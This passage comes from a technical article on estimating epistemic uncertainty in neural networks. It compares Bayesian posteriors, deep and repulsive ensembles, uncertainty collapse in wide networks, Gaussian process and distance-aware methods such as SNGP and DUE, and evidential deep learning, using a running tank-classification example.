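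The ensemble came closer to the near-exact posterior than the factorised Gaussian did, though not as close as the best sampler. All the methods that need less compute were much further off on corrupted photographs, which are the kind of unfamiliar input an ambiguity detector has to handle. The comparison also covers only averaged predictions. The blurred tank and the tank in sunshine have the same average prediction, so a method could match every average in the table and still get the mutual information wrong.

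### Directions that the data leave free

The most exact method in the table was no more accurate on corrupted photographs than one ordinary network, and it was less accurate than every other approximation. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, it labelled 44% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary training. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means that the inputs a model receives in use differ from its training inputs, but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

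The simplest example comes from a standard set of handwritten digits. Many pixels near the border are black (value zero) in every training image. The network multiplies the weights attached to those pixels by zero, so these weights do not affect the likelihood and keep their prior distribution however many digits the training set contains. Ordinary training, which penalises large weights, sets these weights to zero.

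Noise on the border of a test image then does not affect the ordinary network, but each network drawn from the posterior multiplies it by its own random weights. Izmailov and colleagues used a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 and, in one test, noise with a standard deviation of 3. If that noise falls on a hundred border pixels, every hidden unit receives an extra input with a standard deviation of √100 × 3 × 0.1 = 3, which differs from one sampled network to the next.

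The result extends to any linear combination of the inputs that is constant across the training set. In the two-weight tank model, type minus dimness is zero in every training picture, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior spread. This spread lets the exact posterior detect the ambiguity in the tank in sunshine. Keeping the prior spread in such directions also makes the posterior's predictions for noisy digits poor.

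Whether the posterior has failed on the digits depends on what the user wants from it. People can still read the digits, so a classifier that cannot has lost useful accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good representation of uncertainty should not amount to "I have little idea" when an image is still clearly recognisable. But the training set contains no evidence about whether bright border pixels matter. People know from elsewhere that they don't, and a Gaussian prior that treats all weights alike leaves that knowledge out. A posterior that stays uncertain is therefore correct given its prior and the training data.

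This defence has limits, because a learner that correctly reports missing evidence may lose accuracy but should still give reliable probabilities. For two kinds of severe corruption, the near-exact posterior did worse than a single ordinary network on likelihood and calibration as well. Averaged over all corruptions, it did better than the single network on both measures, but it did much worse than deep ensembles when the corruption was severe.

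Izmailov and colleagues also propose a prior that allows little variation in directions where the training inputs barely vary. With this prior, the near-exact posterior was competitive with deep ensembles on corrupted images. But under the same prior, posterior disagreement would not reveal the tank ambiguity. Type minus dimness does not vary in the training pictures, so the prior would keep w₁ − w₂ close to zero. The tank in sunshine would then get a score near zero, with almost no disagreement.

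Weight decay can have the same effect on an ensemble. In the two-weight model, it moves w₁ − w₂ to zero from any starting point, so all members give the tank in sunshine the same score. Without weight decay, training never changes w₁ − w₂, because the pictures affect only w₁ + w₂. If the starting weights come from the prior, the members' scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41, as under the exact posterior. The posteriors of real networks have several modes, so ensemble members may disagree even with weight decay, but a weight decay strength chosen for accuracy could still remove some of the disagreement. Anchored ensembles, which Gillis and Trappenberg list among approximate Bayesian methods, avoid this by pulling each member towards its own draw from the prior instead of zero.

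### Forcing members apart

Separately trained ensemble members may all learn the same shortcut and therefore agree. When Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on digits with ten added pixels that revealed the label, averaging ten fully connected networks raised test accuracy only from 88.70% to 88.73%, but averaging ten convolutional networks raised it from 48.6% to 73.0%.

Repulsive ensembles train the members together and penalise similarity. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) starts with a penalty on similar weights, measured by a function such as

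k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² / h)

where h sets the distance over which the repulsion acts. The function equals 1 for identical networks and falls towards 0 as their weights move apart. Each training step improves a member's fit and also pushes it away from its neighbours. In the two-weight model, the data would hold w₁ + w₂ in place, so the members could spread out only along w₁ − w₂, as the ambiguity requires.

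In a larger network, reordering the hidden units would satisfy this penalty without changing any prediction. Other versions therefore compare the functions themselves. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the update for each member as the gradient of its function's log posterior minus a term that pushes the function away from those already in the ensemble. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists two further options, which compare the networks' internal features or the gradients of their outputs with respect to the inputs.

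A program can compare functions only at particular inputs, and the choice of inputs is critical. The type rule and the brightness rule give the same answers on the tank training pictures, so repulsion there could separate two networks only by making one fit worse. Separating the rules requires pictures on which they disagree, such as a US tank in sunshine. Someone has to supply these pictures, though they don't need labels.

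*Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* sets the strength of the repulsion so that the ensemble converges to the posterior. But if a prior that favours simple rules leaves the type rule with a posterior weight of 0.001, only about one in 200 ensembles of five exact posterior samples would include that rule. Stronger repulsion might make ensembles include it more often, but the members' disagreement would then no longer estimate the posterior's mutual information.

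### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their ensemble method non-Bayesian. They argue that Bayesian averaging assumes one hypothesis is true and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines several models and may do better when none of them is true. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reply that ensembles approximate the Bayesian average better than some methods accepted as Bayesian, and cite the agreement rates in their comparison.

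Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, uses a looser definition that treats the distribution of networks that training produces as the distribution over parameters. The mutual information then measures how much a prediction depends on which of these networks made it. Kirsch finds that this quantity can shrink as networks get wider.

The definitions matter for ambiguity detection because they can give the same two rules very different weights. Suppose the rules have equal posterior probability, but training leads to the brightness rule from 90% of random starts. Five separately trained networks will all sort by brightness 59% of the time, whereas five exact samples from the posterior would do so 3% of the time. An ensemble can also over-represent a rule with low posterior probability. The share of networks that learn each rule depends on how easily training reaches it, and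 need not match the posterior even when the networks are highly accurate on ordinary test pictures.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, try to justify ensembles without treating them as posterior samples. They take a frequentist view, in which the true parameters are fixed and the training data are random. For two labels and a large training set, they show that

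mutual information ≈ V / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the true probability of one label and V is the variance of the best-fitting model's prediction over repeated draws of the training data. The result is in natural units, each equal to 1.44 bits. With p at 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it gives 0.02 units, or 0.029 bits. V shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, and the mutual information shrinks with it.

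The mutual information can be estimated by giving the training examples random weights, refitting the model many times and measuring how much the fitted models disagree. The ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian value provably approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. In a neural network, the disagreement comes partly from reweighting the data and partly from the random initialization and order of training. An ordinary deep ensemble includes only the second part.

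On data sets of object photographs, skin lesions and news articles, the part from reweighting was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part from random training. Ordinary ensembles gave values 0.83 to 0.94 times as large as the random-training part and ranked inputs in much the same order. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture most of an estimate that is correct for large data sets.

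The proof fits the experiments less well than this suggests, because it assumes that the data eventually identify a single true setting of the parameters and that training finds the best fit. Under those conditions, the random start makes no difference, so the part that dominates in the experiments would be zero. Jain and Bates acknowledge that identifiable parameters are a doubtful assumption for deep networks.

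The tank pictures violate it outright. Both rules fit the twenty pictures equally well however the pictures are weighted, so only the randomness of training could produce networks that learn different rules. Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may be a better way to reduce uncertainty than collecting more data. A larger ensemble might reveal that both tank rules are possible, but choosing between them would still require a labelled picture on which they differ.

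## Disagreement that shrinks as networks grow

In experiments, mutual information often falls as networks get larger, even when training data are scarce or the inputs unfamiliar. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. One might instead expect more disagreement in a larger network's posterior, because the network has more weight settings that fit the same training data.

### Large networks with few examples

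Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten networks, varying the layer width and the number of training images. On handwritten digits, average mutual information fell with more data, as they expected, but it also fell with wider layers, where they expected a rise. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it was low for the widest networks trained on the fewest images, where they expected the highest values. This is the "hole" of the title. Dropout gave a similar pattern. Wider networks were more accurate than narrow ones trained on the same images, so poor training does not explain the fall.

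The hole also made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Large networks trained on few photographs gave pictures of house numbers lower scores on average than ordinary test photographs, and detection was worse than chance. Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain why small networks trained on many photographs failed in the same way.

The expectation that disagreement falls with more data has stronger support than the expectation that it grows with model size. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) proves that under exact inference, independent new examples never raise mutual information on average. Its result for model size only compares a large model with an average over its sub-models, not with a particular smaller model. Very wide Bayesian networks approach a Gaussian process with finite, nonzero uncertainty, so exact inference gives no reason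 for disagreement to keep growing with width. A collapse towards zero, however, suggests a poor approximation to the posterior, which is also the explanation Fellaji and colleagues favour. They propose an extra training term, the conflictual loss, intended to make disagreement highest when there are no data. In their experiments, it restored both expected trends without reducing accuracy.

Not every method shows the collapse. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), mutual information fell as vision transformers grew. In another type of image network, it rose with size under a variational method but not under dropout.

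### Ensembles whose members are ensembles

Kirsch's explanation starts with an ensemble in which each member is the average of several networks. Suppose half of all random starts lead to the type rule, which gives the tank in sunshine a 0.95 probability of being American, and half lead to the brightness rule, which gives it 0.05. If each member is a single network, the mutual information between the label and the choice of member is 0.714 bits. If each member averages two networks, a quarter of the members predict 0.95, a quarter predict 0.05, and half contain one network of each kind and predict 0.5. The mutual information falls to 0.357 bits.

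The chain rule of mutual information shows where the rest has gone:

I(y; network) = I(y; member) + I(y; network | member)

The left side is the disagreement among all the individual networks, and grouping them does not change it. On the right, the first term is the disagreement between members, and the second is the average disagreement within a member. As the inner ensembles grow, their averages approach the same prediction, here 0.5, so the first term goes to zero. The table gives the values in bits for a large number of members.

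| Networks per member | Between members | Inside members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.714 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.714 |
| 5 | 0.129 | 0.585 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.653 | 0.714 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.708 | 0.714 |

The predictive entropy is 1 bit in every row, so a program that uses only the members' outputs would treat the tank in sunshine more and more like the blurred tank.

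Kirsch demonstrated the effect on a sine curve with four noisy training points. The ensemble always had ten members, but the number of small networks in each member rose from 1 to 64. Disagreement between the members shrank as they grew, even in the gaps between the training points. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, behaved the same way.

A second test used 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. (They were Wide-ResNet-28-1 networks, although a figure caption lists ResNet-50.) Kirsch grouped them into ensembles ranging from 24 members of one network each to two members of twelve networks each, and used images of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. As the members grew larger, mutual information on the house numbers fell and detection of these images slowly got worse. Part of the fall in mutual information comes from having fewer members, because comparing only two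 members reveals roughly half of the disagreement in the population they come from. The sine-curve test avoids this problem by always using ten members.

### Averaging inside a single network

Kirsch's implicit ensembling hypothesis is that a wide network already works like an ensemble. Each layer adds the outputs of many units, and many image classifiers also average over regions of the picture. If different parts of the network act as different sub-models, its output is close to their average. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. Dropout showed a similar effect in the tank model with a hundred units of each kind.

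Kirsch tested the effect of width by training ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits. The smallest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the largest had layers 128 times as wide. Pictures of clothing served as unfamiliar inputs. In the table, "detection" is the probability that a picture of clothing has higher mutual information than a digit.

| Width | Mean on digits | Mean on clothing | Detection |
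|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

As the networks widened, mutual information on clothing halved, yet detection of clothing improved slightly. Detection depends only on how the pictures rank, and mutual information on digits fell even faster. The average for clothing was about six times the average for digits in the narrowest networks and over eleven times in the widest. Predictive entropy detected clothing slightly better than mutual information at every width.

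Kirsch also suggests a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, while calling it speculative. The suggestion is that such networks all learn the same function whatever their random start, so that disagreement vanishes. The theory does not support this in general. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, show that predictions still vary between random starts at infinite width. For training with squared error, the final function is

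f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the random function the network computes before training, and X and Y are the training inputs and labels. The kernel Θ describes how much training on one input changes the output at another, and at infinite width it is the same for every random start. Training corrects f₀ at the training inputs and carries the corrections over to related inputs. Far from the data, much of f₀ remains, and so does the disagreement. It would vanish only if every network started from the same function, such as zero.

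This remaining disagreement generally differs from that of a Bayesian posterior. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) attribute the difference to randomness missing from f₀. They supply this randomness by adding a fixed random function to each network, so that the trained networks are samples from a Gaussian process posterior in the infinite-width limit.

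A simpler model supports Kirsch's idea better. In a random-feature model, the hidden units keep their random weights and training adjusts only the output weights. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove that when such models have more units than training examples and little or no weight penalty, averaging infinitely many of them gives essentially the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. For Gaussian features and no penalty, the variance between models is proportional to 1/(D − n − 1), where D is the number of units and n the number of examples. With 100 examples, going from 200 units to 2,000 cuts the variance by a factor of about 19, although the training data are the same. Dern and colleagues conclude that the variance measures how much a prediction would change if the model were wider, which is not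 in general a Bayesian uncertainty.

### Recovering the hidden disagreement

If wide networks contain many sub-models, those sub-models should be separable. Kirsch took one of the digit networks at 64 times the base width and trained ten masks, each selecting some rows and columns of every weight matrix. The training rewarded masks for differing from one another and for classifying the training digits correctly. The ten sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of full width, but their predictive entropy was worse at detecting clothing than the original network's.

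Kirsch also split up existing image classifiers by removing the step that averages over regions of the image, which leaves a separate prediction for each region. In several networks, the disagreement between regions was better than the original network's entropy at picking out inaccurate predictions, but calibration was often worse.

Kirsch acknowledges that these results don't prove the hypothesis. The masks come from further training that rewards difference, so they may create disagreement rather than uncover it. Predictions from different regions of a photograph can disagree simply because one region shows a turret and another shows sky. Like dropout, masks could recover the type rule only if the network had learned something about tank type.

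### What a few samples can express

Part of the collapse comes from mathematical limits on small ensembles. With N sampled networks and C classes, mutual information cannot exceed log₂ min(C, N) bits. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) found a further limit that matters when the networks are confident.

Take two networks and two classes. For a given predictive entropy, mutual information is highest when one network is certain and the other accounts for all the doubt. Suppose the first gives "US" a probability of 1 and the second gives "Soviet" a probability of s. Writing h for the entropy of a two-way choice,

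expected conditional entropy = ½ h(s)

predictive entropy = h(s/2)

| s | Expected conditional entropy | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.234 | 0.286 | 0.052 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 38% |
| 2/3 | 0.459 | 0.918 | 0.459 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

When the predictive entropy of two equally weighted networks is below 0.918 bits, mutual information must be less than half of it, whatever the networks have learned. An exact posterior has no such limit. It could give 99.5% of its weight to a rule that assigns probability 1 to "US" and 0.5% to a rule that assigns probability 1 to "Soviet". The predictive entropy would then be 0.045 bits, all of it mutual information. Two equally weighted networks cannot represent this posterior, because each has a weight of 50%. At a predictive entropy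 of 0.045 bits, mutual information can make up at most 11% of the total with two networks, 37% with ten and 78% with a hundred.

Christensen and colleagues call the impossible combinations the infeasible region. It lies entirely below an expected conditional entropy of log(2)/N, which is 0.5 bits for two networks and 0.1 bits for ten. The researchers prove the shape of its boundary for two classes, and simulations support their conjecture for more than two.

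Small ensembles also underestimate mutual information on average. In the earlier table, the column for disagreement inside members also gives the average estimate for each ensemble size. Five networks give 0.585 bits on average when the true value is 0.714. The 0.129-bit difference is the average KL divergence of the ensemble's mean prediction from the true mean.

Christensen and colleagues reduce this bias with the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each network left out in turn:

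corrected value = N × full estimate − (N − 1) × average of the leave-one-out estimates

The correction needs no further runs of the networks, but it can't account for a rule that none of them learned. In the example, all five networks learn the same rule in one of every sixteen ensembles, and the estimate is then zero with or without the correction.

In tests of EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers, larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting held-out classes. But as the networks grew from 4 to 41 million parameters, mutual information's share of total uncertainty fell, to about 20% in the largest. Using more samples raised the share. After the jackknife correction, however, average mutual information was mostly flat once there were at least as many samples as classes, so the extra samples seem mainly to have removed an underestimate.

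Implicit ensembling alone can't explain these results. Internal averaging by itself would leave predictive entropy unchanged and raise expected conditional entropy, as in the chain-rule example. In the EfficientNets, expected conditional entropy fell along with mutual information, so growing confidence must explain part of the decline in mutual information. Christensen and colleagues argue that this confidence moves more inputs towards the infeasible region, though they don't consider it the only cause.

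Some decline in disagreement is also reasonable, because larger networks make fewer mistakes. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compares the disagreement in ensembles of language models with the avoidable error that remains after averaging their predictions. In one model family, the fitted curves imply that ten times as many parameters would reduce disagreement by 31% and the remaining avoidable error by 42%. Disagreement would then reflect a growing share of the avoidable error, although this result depends on an uncertain estimate of how much error is unavoidable.

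### Alarm thresholds

A fixed alarm threshold does not carry over from one network to another. In Kirsch's digit experiment, a threshold of 0.15 is below the average mutual information for clothing images in the narrowest networks and above it in the widest, which are the better detectors. Changing the number of samples also shifts the values. When five networks are each nearly certain of one of two labels, mutual information is close to 0 bits for a 5–0 vote, 0.72 bits for 4–1 and 0.97 bits for 3–2. Any threshold well inside the range from 0 to 0.72 then raises an alarm even if only one network disagrees with the others.

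A user can instead set the threshold by rank, for example at the value that only 1% of familiar held-out inputs exceed, and reset it whenever the architecture, the training set or the number of samples changes. This works if unfamiliar inputs still rank above familiar ones, as they did for the digit networks at every width. It would not have worked for Fellaji and Pennerath's large networks trained on few photographs, because the house numbers tended to rank below the familiar images.

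## Gaussian process variance as distance between inputs

A Gaussian process represents its posterior without sampling networks, so its uncertainty does not depend on how many networks are sampled or how wide they are. For numerical outputs, the posterior has an exact formula, and when the kernel is fixed, its variance depends on how far an input lies from the training inputs, not on their labels. The variance can therefore be low where rival rules conflict and high where they agree.

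### The regression formulas

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and its kernel, k(x, x′), is its covariance function. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

The kernel is near 1 for inputs that are close together, so their outputs are almost equal. For distant inputs it is near 0, and their outputs are almost unrelated. The length scale ℓ determines what counts as distant.

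Let y be the list of training labels and s² the variance of their noise. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and k\* the list of kernel values between a new input x and each training input. If the prior mean is zero, the posterior for the function's value at x is Gaussian, with

mean = k\*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k\*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k\*

where I is the identity matrix. The labels y appear in the mean but not in the variance.

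Suppose the length scale is 1 and the only training example is a noiseless observation at 0. At distance d, the mean is exp(−d²/2) times the label, and the variance is 1 − exp(−d²).

| Distance | Mean if the label is 1 | Mean if the label is −3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | −2.65 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | −1.82 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.41 | 0.98 |

The variance is the same after a label of −3, which is three standard deviations from the prior mean, as after a label of 1. The mutual information between a new label and the function is ½ log₂(1 + variance/s²), which ranks inputs in the same order as the variance. A learner with a fixed kernel could therefore choose all the inputs to query before seeing any labels.

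### Near pictures and far pictures

In the tank case, a more distant input can be less ambiguous. Suppose two numbers, light and outline, describe each picture. Light is +1 for the sunny day and −1 for the cloudy one. Outline is +0.1 for a US tank and −0.1 for a Soviet one. The outline values are closer together because a tank fills few pixels, so changing the tank alters the picture much less than changing the weather does.

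Suppose a Gaussian process with length scale 1 is trained on two pictures, a Soviet tank in sunshine labelled −1 and a US tank under cloud labelled +1. A new picture of a US tank in sunshine is only 0.2 from the Soviet training picture, and the model's prediction for it has mean −0.97 and variance 0.04. If the correct rule is to label by tank type, the model confidently gives the wrong label.

A picture of a US tank at dusk has a light value of −4. The type rule and the brightness rule both label it "US", but it is 3 units from the nearest training picture, and its variance is 1.00 to two decimal places.

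These results are correct for this prior. The kernel makes a function very improbable if it changes sharply between similar pictures, as the type rule does here. The prior also gives weight to smooth functions that fit both training pictures and then change direction at dusk. A length scale of 0.05 for outline would raise the variance for the tank in sunshine to 0.98, but it would also raise the variance for a familiar tank whose outline had changed because the camera had moved.

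### Labels matter in classification

In classification, mutual information depends on the mean as well as the variance, and therefore on the labels. Houlsby and colleagues give each input a score f(x) with a Gaussian process prior, and convert it into a label probability with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The exact posterior is no longer Gaussian, so they start from a Gaussian approximation with mean μ and variance σ² at the input. The mutual information is then approximately

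h(Φ(μ / √(σ² + 1))) − C / √(σ² + C²) × exp(−μ² / (2(σ² + C²)))

where h is the binary entropy in bits and C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04. The formula replaces the entropy of a single function's prediction with a bell-shaped curve that differs from it by less than 0.003 bits.

With a variance of 1, the mutual information is 0.28 bits if the mean is 0 and 0.12 bits if the mean is 2. An input between training examples with opposite labels can therefore have higher mutual information than an equally distant input whose neighbours all have the same label.

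Despite this dependence on labels, the mutual information is still low for the US tank in sunshine, because its nearest neighbour is a Soviet tank, which moves the mean away from zero, and because its variance is low.

### Uncertainty about which features matter

Rival concepts reappear if the learner is uncertain about the kernel itself. Automatic relevance determination gives each feature j its own length scale:

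k(x, x′) = exp(−½ × sum over j of (x_j − x′_j)² / ℓ_j²)

If ℓ_j is very large, differences in feature j have almost no effect on the output. A posterior over the length scales is therefore a posterior over which features matter. In the tank case, the length scale for light corresponds to the variable L, the relevance of light, which Taylor and colleagues gave as an example of a "right variable".

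Suppose the features are type and dimness, each +1 or −1 in the training pictures. A type kernel ignores dimness, and a dimness kernel ignores type. The two features have the same value in every training picture, so the two kernels give identical matrices K and fit the labels equally well. With equal priors, each kernel has a posterior probability of one half. The common shortcut of keeping only the best-fitting length scales would lose this ambiguity.

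Houlsby and colleagues propose keeping a posterior over settings such as length scales, for example by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Their method averages out nuisance parameters, so the learner can choose queries to learn about the function and ignore the length scales. It can also do the reverse, counting only disagreement between kernels, which they suggest may make sense for automatic relevance determination.

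The table compares this with counting disagreement about both kernel and function. It assumes the training labels have fixed the scores at +2 for the US pictures and −2 for the Soviet ones, and the score has a prior standard deviation of 2. Both kernels have a length scale of 1 for the feature they use. The blurred tank has a value of 0 for both features, and the tank at dusk has a dimness of 4.

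| Picture | "US" under type kernel | "US" under brightness kernel | Information about kernel and function | Information about kernel only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tank in sunshine | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| US tank at dusk | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Blurred tank, middling light | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

Treating the function as a nuisance halves the value for the tank at dusk and removes it for the blurred tank, but leaves the tank in sunshine unchanged. The method isolates uncertainty about which feature matters. It works here because someone supplied tank type as a feature. If the inputs were raw pixels, the length scales could show which pixels matter, but not whether tank type matters, because no single pixel records it.

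### Distances between learned features

Deep kernel learning applies the kernel to features from a neural network. If g(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer, the kernel becomes k(g(x), g(x′)), and training adjusts the network and the kernel together. The uncertainty then depends on where the network maps an input. The network may map quite different inputs to nearly the same point, a failure that *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) calls feature collapse.

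They trace the failure to the training objective, which includes a penalty on the logarithm of the determinant of K + s²I. For two noiseless training points at feature distance d, the determinant is 1 − exp(−d²), which falls from 0.63 at distance 1 to 0.01 at distance 0.1. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving features together. Fitting the labels keeps pictures with different labels apart, but it doesn't preserve differences that aren't needed to predict the labels. A network that had learned to tell the tanks apart by brightness could give the US tank in sunshine the same features as the Soviet training pictures, where the variance is lowest.

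The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) counters collapse by limiting how much each layer can distort distances. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) applies it to residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. Spectral normalisation rescales the weights so that the corrections to two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between those inputs. If α is below 1, each block multiplies that distance by something between 1 − α and 1 + α. This guarantee weakens with depth, since ten blocks with α at 0.5 could still shrink a distance by a factor of 1,024.

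SNGP then replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process built from 1,024 random features. Liu and colleagues used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well the uncertainty of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs identified pictures of house numbers. SNGP scored 0.990, compared with 0.976 without spectral normalisation and 0.964 for an ensemble of ten networks. SNGP took 6 milliseconds per picture, compared with 38 for the ensemble.

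Van Amersfoort and colleagues object that the random features turn the Gaussian process into a linear model with finitely many weights, so its variance goes to zero everywhere as the training set grows, even in regions with no data. Their method, Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), instead uses inducing points, a small set of learned reference points that stand in for the training set. Ten were enough for CIFAR-10. An image of a house number had higher uncertainty than an ordinary photograph with probability 0.958 under DUE, 0.940 under SNGP, 0.967 under an ensemble of five networks and 0.932 under an ordinary network.

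In another deep kernel method, the same probability was 0.498, no better than chance, without a constraint on distances and 0.959 with one. But the unconstrained version used a different type of network, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain. DUE sets its spectral limit at 3, too high for the theorem about residual blocks to apply.

Distance is the right measure when the danger is a lack of similar cases. To predict how a patient will respond to a treatment, a model needs data on similar patients both with and without it. On a data set of about 750 infants, van Amersfoort and colleagues let models refer 10% of cases to an expert. DUE's error on the remaining cases was 0.48 when it referred the most uncertain cases and 0.91 when it referred cases at random. For an ensemble of five, the errors were 0.76 and 1.14.

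### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests are less favourable to SNGP than the original results. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other methods, including two that also measure distance in feature space. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) uses the distance to the centre of each class. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian to each class's features and treats low density as epistemic uncertainty. The table gives the probability that an unfamiliar image has higher uncertainty than a familiar one. "Near" images resemble the training classes more than "far" ones.

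| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | not tested | not tested | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

SNGP did worse than an ordinary network in all four tests. Tuning may be part of the reason, since *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) notes that SNGP relies on settings chosen by hand. DDU did well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on the near images for ImageNet. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) found that DDU and DUQ did worse on recordings of brain signals than every other method tested, including the confidence of an ordinary network.

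Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor test of whether a method finds ambiguity. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best possible score for this task is the ratio between the densities of unfamiliar and familiar inputs, which does not depend on labels. They also ranked fourteen methods, including SNGP and DDU, by how well their uncertainty identified avoidable error, the part of a classifier's expected loss that would disappear if it predicted the true label probabilities. They estimated those probabilities from about fifty human labels per CIFAR-10 photograph. This ranking was almost unrelated to the rankings for detecting unfamiliar images, with correlations of 0.18 for near images and 0.04 for far ones.

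SNGP does better when it is tested against a known posterior. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took the inputs of 13 real data sets and generated numerical outputs from known priors, which let them calculate the true epistemic uncertainty. A version of SNGP was one of the two best of 17 methods. Its rank correlation with the true values was 0.65, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning without spectral normalisation. One of the three priors was itself a Gaussian process, which favours methods of this kind, but the same methods also led under the other two.

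Wizgall and colleagues then trained the methods on white wines and tested whether their uncertainty was higher for red ones. On all the wines, SNGP scored 0.976, but a simple measure of distance from the training data scored 0.982. Among red and white wines at matching distances, SNGP fell to 0.547, close to chance. These red wines differed from the white ones in how their chemical properties were combined, much as the US tank in sunshine combines a familiar tank with familiar light. A deep ensemble did best on them because its members disagreed more about red wine, but scored only 0.666. A classifier trained on both kinds of wine reached 0.954, so the measurements contained far more information about the difference than the ensemble's disagreement captured.

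## Evidential deep learning

Measuring an ensemble's disagreement requires running every network in it. Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output a second-order distribution directly, so one run yields both a prediction and a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues say the main motive for this work was to avoid the computation needed to run or train many networks. Training is difficult because the network learns from labels, and a single label contains no information about how wide the distribution should be.

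### Parameters as counts

For classification, the usual output is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of label probabilities. It has one positive parameter α_k for each of the K labels, and its density at the list p₁, …, p_K is proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

Let S be the sum of the Dirichlet parameters α_k. The mean probability of label k is α_k / S, and a larger S concentrates the distribution more around its mean. With two labels, the Dirichlet reduces to a Beta distribution.

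The parameters behave like counts. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform belief about a coin's probability of heads. Seeing heads multiplies the density by that probability, which adds 1 to the corresponding parameter. After nine heads and nine tails, the belief is Beta(10, 10).

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) defines the evidence for a label as e_k = α_k − 1 and the overall uncertainty as K / S. In its example with ten labels, a network assigns 40 units of evidence to the first label and none to the others. The parameters α_k are then 41 for the first label and 1 for each of the other nine, so their sum S is 50. The mean probability of the first label is 41/50, or 0.82, and the uncertainty is 10/50, or 0.2.

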